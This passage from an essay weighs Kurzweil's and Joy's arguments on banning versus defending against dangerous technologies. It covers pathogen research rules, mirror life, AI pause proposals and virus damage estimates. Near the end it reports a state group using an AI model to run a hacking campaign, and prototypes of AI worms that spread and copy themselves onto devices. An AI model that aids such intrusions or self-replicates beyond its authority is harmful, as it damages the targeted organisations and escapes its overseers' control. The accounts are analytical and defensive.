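Biologists and governments have since tried to restrain several other kinds of research. One is gain-of-function research, which gives a pathogen new abilities, often to learn how it might evolve. In 2011 two teams altered H5N1 bird flu so that it spread through the air between ferrets. In January 2012 influenza researchers agreed to stop such experiments for 60 days, but the pause lasted about a year. From 2014 to 2017 the US government paused funding for work likely to make influenza, SARS and MERS viruses more dangerous, then replaced the pause with case-by-case review. In May 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to suspend dangerous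 gain-of-function projects.

A permanent rule followed on 20 July 2026. The U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) ends federal funding for seven kinds of work where the results could seriously harm society. These include helping a pathogen spread or resist drugs, and reconstructing an extinct one. Researchers who break the rule can lose federal funding for up to five years. Extending the rule to privately funded research would need new legislation, and scientists may still design dangerous organisms on a computer. Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026) gives the 1918 virus as an example of what the policy covers. The government will therefore no longer pay anyone to rebuild that virus, but the data that worried Kurzweil and Joy remain public.

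On paper this is fine-grained relinquishment, since it covers only research with specific outcomes. In practice it is broader, because it applies to every pathogen, while earlier rules relied on lists, and because scientists must judge before an experiment whether a dangerous result is likely. They have disagreed about this even after experiments were finished. In 2021 the National Institutes of Health, the main US funder of medical research, disclosed that mice in an experiment it had funded in Wuhan became sicker from an altered bat coronavirus than from the original. Critics called this gain-of-function research, and the agency replied that its rules did not cover it.

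Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long wanted stricter rules, told reporters that the new policy could be too loose or too strict. According to Huxiu, 40 projects suspended in 2025 remain on hold, and about half of them concern tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down 'dangerous' gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* reports that the American Society for Microbiology warned that the ban will weaken the country's response to future outbreaks. The society is making Kurzweil's argument about patients, which has force here because some of the same experiments serve both defence and attack. It is too early to say whether the ban will hold. Universities have until mid-January 2027 to set up the committees that will review such work, and the policy does not bind other countries.

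Restraint has already failed at least once for heritable genome editing, which changes DNA in ways that can pass to later generations. A UNESCO panel called for a halt in 2015 (Genetic Literacy Project, *UNESCO bioethics panel calls for moratorium on human genome editing*, 2015). Three years later, the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to resist HIV. He had kept the work largely secret, which fits Kurzweil's argument about bans, but a Chinese court sent him to prison for three years. Doctors can still edit a patient's own blood cells to treat sickle-cell disease, because those changes don't pass to children. Commercial interest in editing embryos is growing, though, and in 2025 the American company Preventive raised about $30 million to study how to do it safely.

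The narrowest of these limits concerns mirror bacteria. Many molecules in living things could exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands, but life uses only one form of each. A bacterium made entirely from the opposite forms might evade the immune systems of people, animals and plants, and the viruses that kill bacteria might be unable to infect it. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned against making one. Some had worked towards mirror life before deciding against it, according to The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror*. The group wanted research on individual mirror molecules to continue, because these could make longer-lasting drugs.

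So far the limit has held. Ireland (2026), in *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*, found no group known to be making mirror organisms, though the EU, the United States and China had all funded past projects. The July 2026 policy also bars federal funding for creating them. But Kalra, Crawford and colleagues (2026), in *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, note that some laboratories have said they aim to build a mirror cell, and nobody could build one yet anyway. Glickstein (2026), in *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life*, estimates that a mirror cell is 10 to 30 years away.

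Mirror life also shows a problem with Kurzweil's preference for narrow bans. A narrow ban blocks less research than a broad one, but it allows work that makes the banned thing easier to create. Scientists have already made mirror enzymes that copy mirror genetic material, and other teams are trying to build ordinary cells from scratch. Both kinds of work are legal and useful, and together they bring a mirror cell closer.

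### Pausing AI

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. Thousands of people signed, including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and Elon Musk. Kurzweil did not sign, and in *My opinion on delaying AI development for large language models* (Kurzweil, 2023) he called the letter's criterion too vague to be practical and said that anyone who paused might fall far behind companies or nations that refused. He also listed ways AI could help medicine, education and renewable energy, and wanted a "more tailored" way to address safety concerns.

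These are mostly his arguments from 2000, but he was now using them against a much smaller proposal, a temporary halt to only the most powerful systems. He was right that the criterion was vague. OpenAI had not disclosed GPT-4's size or training computation, so outsiders had no clear way to tell which systems would exceed it. But in his letter he did not name a tailored limit he would accept.

No leading laboratory paused. That fits what Kurzweil said about coordination, but it doesn't show that a compulsory pause would fail, because no government imposed one. It also doesn't show whether a pause would have been a good idea. A laboratory might have carried on because it thought the danger was small, or because it feared its rivals would.

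In October 2025 the same institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, AI that outperforms people at essentially all mental tasks. The ban would last until scientists broadly agreed that superintelligence could be developed safely and the public strongly supported developing it. Bengio signed again, joined by Geoffrey Hinton, who shared a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks. The proposal would leave most uses of AI alone, so it is closer to fine-grained relinquishment. But AI developers can't be sure beforehand how capable a new model will be, whereas an engineer who designs a replicator knows that it will copy itself. A cautious ban would therefore have to stop AI developers well short of superintelligence, giving up more of the benefits that Kurzweil wanted to protect.

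Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) that the company had voluntarily delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment, the work of making AI act as people intend. Its smaller-scale research continued. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (December 2026) that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days.

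The delay shows that a leading company can choose to hold back for a few weeks, so "economic suicide" is too strong a term for a short pause. If the forecast is roughly right, it also shows how little one company can achieve alone, which supports Kurzweil's point about coordination. Neither shows whether the benefits of a longer pause by all the leading companies would outweigh the drawbacks. Six weeks of work on security might also matter more than the few days gained.

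In a podcast released on 6 December 2026, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, spoke more directly about what would be desirable. Sanders (2026) reports in *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near* that Altman was not very confident that nothing would go wrong if people let AI improve itself without restriction. He said there would have to be "limits about how fast and how far that is allowed to go". This is a notable concession, because Altman calls himself a natural accelerationist and his company profits from faster progress. However, rules that bind everyone could also suit a company already near the front. His remark is not evidence that governments could agree on such limits or catch anyone who broke them.

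Joy didn't foresee that companies would train the most capable AI models in enormous data centres full of specialised chips, which inspectors could find much more easily than a small biology laboratory. This advantage will shrink as computation gets cheaper and developers learn to train equally capable models with less of it.

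## Building defences, 2000 to 2026

A ban that most people obey still leaves a danger from those who break it, and Kurzweil wanted defences ready against them. Joy had considered defences in 2000 and rejected them.

Joy began with the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's plan for a shield against Soviet missiles. He quoted the writer Arthur C. Clarke, who thought local defences might let through only a few percent of missiles but called the idea of shielding the whole country nonsense. Clarke guessed that a total defence might be possible in a century or so, but that the same work would produce weapons far worse than missiles. Joy expected shields against GNR technologies to come too late and to have side effects at least as dangerous as the threat. Drexler had proposed a nanotechnological immune system to protect the living world from dangerous replicators, but Joy thought nothing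 could stop the system from attacking it instead.

An imperfect shield is even worse against replicators than against missiles, because a single replicator that gets through can multiply. But Joy argues his case in detail only for missiles and nanobots. He gives genetic engineering a couple of sentences, and vaccines are a counterexample, since a vaccine is usually far safer than the disease it prevents.

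### Regulators, police and a central server

Kurzweil calls for regulation in his essay but says little else about it. In 2003 he told Congress that existing rules on food, drugs and materials were enough for the nanotechnology of the time, which mostly involved adding tiny particles to plastics, textiles and medicines.

Kurzweil was more specific about surveillance, pointing out that intelligence agencies already used software to pick out words in a large flow of telephone calls. He expected a hard struggle to balance privacy against protection, and gave as examples the FBI's email-monitoring system, Carnivore, and proposals for a "trap door" that would let the police read encrypted messages. By 2003 he thought these controversies had died down after the attacks of 11 September 2001.

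In 2013 Edward Snowden revealed that the National Security Agency was collecting the phone records of millions of Americans. A federal privacy board reviewed the programme and found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the records had made a concrete difference to a terrorism investigation. Congress ended the bulk collection in 2015. Outsiders can also use trap doors built for the authorities. In 2024 American officials found that Chinese hackers had broken into phone companies, including systems that carry out court-ordered wiretaps. Like Kurzweil's plan, Joy's inspections would have reduced people's privacy.

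The broadcast architecture is the most technical of Kurzweil's protections. A living cell carries its copying instructions in its DNA, so each copy can make more. Merkle's replicators would have to get their instructions from a central server and destroy them after use, so each new replicator would start without any.

In his 2003 testimony Kurzweil explained how someone could defeat this safeguard. An attacker could modify a replicator to keep the instructions and pass them on. Designers could give replicators too little memory to hold the full set, but the attacker could add memory. Designers could also encrypt the instructions and make them expire, but Kurzweil said that people had easily stripped similar protections from music files, and that once the instructions were unprotected anyone could copy them.

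He concluded that such measures would probably prevent accidents but could fail against a determined opponent. This is a serious limit, because Drexler decided a year later that a runaway replicator would most likely have to be made deliberately. Nobody has been able to test the design, since working nanobots don't exist.

### Defence as the priority

Kurzweil told Congress that Joy's article was effective because it imagined future dangers let loose on today's unprepared world. But he said defences would improve along with the dangers, and by the time anyone could make gray goo there would be "blue goo", police nanobots to fight it. He thought it was too early to design blue goo, but wanted much more money for defences against biological attack. Later that year he described the task as "a race, and there is no alternative", according to the Kurzweil Library's *Promise and Peril of the 21st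 Century* (2003).

Kurzweil answered Joy's "autoimmune" objection by saying that the human immune system can also attack the body, yet people would die within weeks without one. That is a good reply to anyone who rejects defences merely because they carry risks, but it is less convincing for a single system that protects the whole planet. Autoimmune disease harms one person at a time, and our immune systems evolved over a very long history in which many individuals died, whereas a planetary system might not get a second chance after a serious failure.

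Joy was right that a defence can itself do serious damage. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers and disrupted airlines and hospitals. *Rewriting History* (Johansmeyer, 2026), a study of the costliest cyber events since 1998, puts the loss at about $1.7 billion, more than for any attack it lists for that year. Kurzweil was also right that people would keep the defence anyway, and in this case technicians could repair the machines.

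Kurzweil also argued that broad bans would prevent people from developing defences. He said software defenders had kept viruses under control because responsible people could easily get the knowledge they needed, and that restricting it would have slowed them. The argument is persuasive for software, but he was less consistent about biology, since two years later he wanted the government to withdraw the 1918 flu genome from public view.

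Kurzweil complained that a bioterrorist doesn't have to put "innovations" through the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), while scientists working on defences do. He added that a single death in a gene therapy trial could halt the field, even though millions of people needed the treatments. He wanted faster approval, and said officials were discussing whether to accept animal studies when infecting people would be unethical. The FDA had adopted such a rule in 2002.

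The FDA approved the smallpox drug tecovirimat under that rule in 2018 because it protected animals from related viruses. Doctors later tried it on people with mpox, a relative of smallpox, but in two trials reported in 2024 it did not heal their sores any faster. It might still work against smallpox, but a country that stockpiles drugs without human trials has to accept that some of them may not work.

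### What computer viruses cost

Kurzweil's main evidence for defence was the success of antivirus software. In 2000 he wrote that the damage from self-replicating software was "much less than one-tenth of 1 percent" of the benefit of computers and networks. He gave no figures, and by 2003 he had changed this to "a small fraction". The original claim is easy to test with an estimate of the damage. If losses were $10 billion, for example, benefits would have to exceed $10 trillion for the claim to hold.

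The consulting firm Computer Economics estimated that viruses did $17.1 billion of damage worldwide in 2000, including the cost of removing them, restoring files and lost working time (*Virus Attacks Cost Organizations $17.1 Billion in 2000*, 2002). About half came from one outbreak, the Love Bug, according to the firm's *Malicious Code Attacks Had $13.2 Billion Economic Impact in 2001* (2002). A British firm, Mi2g, put the cost of all digital attacks in 2000 at $25 billion to $30 billion, according to a report to Congress by Cashell, Jackson and colleagues, *The Economic Impact of Cyber-Attacks* (2004).

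Three months before Kurzweil's essay, InformationWeek's *Study Finds Computer Viruses and Hacking Take $1.6 Trillion Toll on Worldwide Economy* (2000) reported a much larger figure, based on a survey of 4,900 technology professionals. It also projected that the world would lose 39,363 person-years of work. Dividing the $1.6 trillion by that number gives about $40 million per person-year. The survey counted lost sales too, but they can hardly explain such a high figure.

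The FBI received reports of $20.9 billion in losses from online crime for 2025, up 26 percent from 2024. Fraud made up 85 percent of this, according to Help Net Security's *Cybercrime losses break the $20 billion mark* (2026), and most fraud involves tricking people rather than infecting computers. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Report* (2026) lists 5,219 complaints about ransomware (software that locks files until the victim pays), other malware and botnets, out of more than a million complaints. CyberScoop puts reported ransomware losses at $32.3 million.

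| Year | Losses covered | Amount | Benefits needed to keep losses at 0.1 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | Viruses, worldwide (Computer Economics) | $17.1 billion | $17.1 trillion |
| 2000 | All digital attacks, worldwide (Mi2g) | $25–30 billion | $25–30 trillion |
| 2000 | Viruses and hacking, worldwide (InformationWeek) | $1.6 trillion | $1,600 trillion |
| 2025 | All online crime reported to the FBI | $20.9 billion | $20.9 trillion |
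| 2025 | Ransomware reported to the FBI | $32.3 million | $32.3 billion |

The whole world economy produced about $34 trillion in 2000. For Kurzweil's percentage to be right, even the lowest estimate for that year, $17 billion, would require computers to have provided benefits worth half of that output. That isn't plausible, so his percentage was probably too low. His broader point still holds, since $17 billion was about 0.05 percent of the world economy and nobody proposed giving up computers to avoid that loss.

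The 2025 ransomware figure easily passes his test, but it is far too low, because many victims never report attacks and the FBI leaves out lost business. Johansmeyer estimates that the 2024 ransomware attack on Change Healthcare, an American payments company, cost $1.6 billion, about 50 times the ransomware losses reported to the FBI for all of 2025. Ransomware is also a poor measure of self-replication, because hackers often break in and install it themselves.

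Johansmeyer's list is more useful for that purpose. It covers 24 events that each cost at least $800 million in 2025 dollars. Of the total losses, 82 percent date from 1998 to 2004, when viruses and worms dominated. (A worm is a program that spreads between computers by itself.) The last self-replicating programs on the list are WannaCry and NotPetya, both from 2017. This fits Kurzweil's claim that defenders learned to contain such programs.

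The size of the fall is very uncertain, though. Many of the large early figures come from Mi2g, which put the damage from the SoBig worm of 2003 at about $31 billion, while Computer Economics put it at $1.1 billion. Cashell and colleagues called the methods behind such estimates "basically anecdotal" and noted that both firms sold security services. Recorded losses may have fallen partly because Mi2g stopped supplying estimates.

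Kurzweil also left out the cost of the defences. The research company Gartner forecast that organisations would spend $213 billion on information security in 2025. Only part of that is for stopping self-replicating software, but the total is far more than the direct losses in most of these estimates.

Past losses are also a poor guide to the worst case. The computer scientists Nicholas Weaver and Vern Paxson estimated that a worm designed to wipe disks and damage hardware could cost $50 billion or more, according to Redmond Channel Partner's *Researchers Estimate Worst-Case Worm Damage at $50 Billion* (2004). Joy worried about a single disaster of that sort in biology, so low average losses would not have reassured him.

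### Bodies can't be patched

Kurzweil expected people to respond far more intensely to a deadly replicator than to a computer virus. He also thought more people release computer viruses because these viruses rarely kill anyone. Both points are reasonable, but even an intense response needs tools that work in time.

Software defenders have advantages that doctors lack. They can send a repair to millions of machines in hours, test it without risking lives, and restore a wiped computer from a backup. Even so, repairs often fail to reach everyone. About two months before the WannaCry worm spread, Microsoft released a fix for the flaw that the worm exploited, but many organisations had not installed it. The closest equivalent to a patch for people is a vaccine, which has to be tested, manufactured and injected into each person.

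COVID-19 tested how fast scientists could build a defence against a new virus. Scientists published the virus's genome in January 2020, and the American company Moderna settled the design of its vaccine about two days later. Volunteers received the first doses in March. Britain began vaccinating the public with a vaccine from Pfizer and BioNTech on 8 December, 11 months after the genome was published. The fastest previous vaccine, for mumps, took about four years to develop.

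By that December about 1.5 million people had died of confirmed COVID-19. The World Health Organization later estimated that the pandemic caused about 4.5 million excess deaths in 2020 and 10 million in 2021. Vaccine supply was a large part of the problem. By the end of 2021, fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had received a dose. In most countries, COVID-19 killed under 1 percent of the people it infected. A much deadlier engineered virus could do enormous harm in 11 months, though people would probably isolate more strictly.

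Testing and production took most of the year, which supports Kurzweil's complaint about delay. Governments shortened the delay by paying companies to manufacture vaccines before the trials had finished, and regulators helped by reviewing results as they arrived. But the trials were still needed to show whether each vaccine worked. The German company CureVac used the same basic technology as Moderna, but in 2021 its first vaccine turned out to be only about 48 percent effective.

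Kurzweil was wrong about which defence would come first. He told Congress that scientists would not have time to develop a specific remedy for each new threat, and that they were close to more general antiviral drugs. Twenty-three years later, no approved drug works against viruses as widely as common antibiotics work against bacteria. One antibiotic can attack many kinds of bacteria because they share machinery that human cells lack, whereas viruses use the machinery of human cells and differ greatly from one family to another.

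In 2011 a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology reported a compound that worked against 15 viruses in laboratory cells, but it never became a medicine. Remdesivir, which doctors had already tested against Ebola, was available early in the COVID-19 pandemic but helped only modestly. Paxlovid, a much better drug, arrived in December 2021, a year after the vaccines.

Vaccine makers came closer to what Kurzweil wanted with messenger RNA, which lets them reuse the same method for each vaccine and change only the genetic sequence. Political support for the technology has been less dependable than he assumed. In August 2025 the US health department began winding down 22 messenger RNA projects worth almost $500 million.

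### When the defence is also a weapon

Kurzweil (2024) returned to his old title in *The Promise and Peril of AI*, published in *Time* that June. He imagines people telling an AI system to stop an incoming nuclear attack, and concedes that a system general enough to succeed could also attack. His simpler example is a drone that delivers medicine to a hospital and could later carry a bomb there. His point is close to Clarke's warning about missile defence, which Joy quoted in 2000.

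Kurzweil still opposes most bans. He doubts that people would want their own side to give up autonomous weapons while an enemy kept them, and says it is very hard to restrict any fundamental AI capability. He also worries that an arms race would lead countries to neglect safety. His main remedy is now better government and social institutions, and he wants AI's powers to be "broadly distributed". That would help prevent any one group from dominating, but it would also give dangerous abilities to more people, which was Joy's original fear.

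Kurzweil takes hope from the fact that nobody has fought a nuclear war. This only weakly supports putting defence first, because no country had a shield that could stop a large attack. Governments relied on restraint and the threat of retaliation, and were sometimes lucky.

Computer security offers the best evidence so far on whether AI favours attackers or defenders. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its model Claude to carry out most of a hacking campaign against about 30 organisations. The hackers got into a few of them. In August 2025, at a contest run by the Pentagon's research agency, AI systems found 54 flaws that the organisers had planted in widely used software and fixed 43 of them. They also found 18 flaws that were already in the software.

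AI could also revive the self-replicating programs that defenders had contained. Mogensen's *Scientists just built a powerful AI computer worm* (2026) describes a prototype that learns as it spreads. Its makers hope it will help people prepare. Page's *You can't patch your way out of it* (2026) reports that such a worm can be cheap and make choices normally made by human hackers, though some experts saw no reason to panic. In October Anthropic warned that small AI models might soon copy themselves onto smart televisions and household appliances, according to CBS News' *"AI worms" may soon be able to self-replicate and infect smart devices* (2026). eNCA's *Why AI makes computer worms harder to stop* (2026) places the warning in a series of similar studies.

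These are prototypes and warnings, and they don't show that attackers have gained more overall. AI helps both attackers and defenders find flaws, so much depends on how quickly people install the fixes. Large software companies can do this in days, but owners of old televisions and appliances may never do it, which will probably give attackers the advantage on those devices.

### Later plans to put defence first

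In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed "differential technological development", which means slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up those that reduce the danger. Like Kurzweil, he doubted that a ban could hold forever, but he argued that people could influence the order in which technologies arrive. A nanotechnological defence would be far more useful if it came before the weapon. Kurzweil expected defences to keep pace and asked for more money to make sure of it, whereas Bostrom also wanted to delay the threat. His plan requires someone to tell the two kinds of technology apart, which is difficult when one AI system can both create danger and reduce it.

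Vitalik Buterin, a cofounder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, called his version "defensive acceleration" in *My techno-optimism* (2023). He favours technologies that protect people without giving a central authority more power, such as secure software, better ventilation and ultraviolet lamps that kill airborne germs. Cleaning the air is a good answer to Kurzweil's problem with antivirals, because a filter can remove a virus that nobody has identified. It also requires none of the surveillance or central servers on Kurzweil's list.

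Buterin later decided that building defences might not be enough. In *d/acc: one year later* (2025), he suggested that governments prepare a way to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 percent for a year or two if AI became an urgent danger. The goal of this temporary relinquishment would be to give defenders more time.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan call societal resilience, or society's ability to absorb harm, the most neglected defence against AI risks and urge governments to reform their institutions. They expect AI's effects to depend more on how fast people and organisations change than on what the models can do. If they are right, society may have the time to prepare that Joy thought it would lack.

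Johansmeyer reaches a similar view from the history of cyberattacks. He argues that no defence stops every attack, so it makes sense to spend more on recovering quickly. This works well when an attack disables computers for a week, but it would help much less with a pathogen that killed a large share of the people needed for the recovery.
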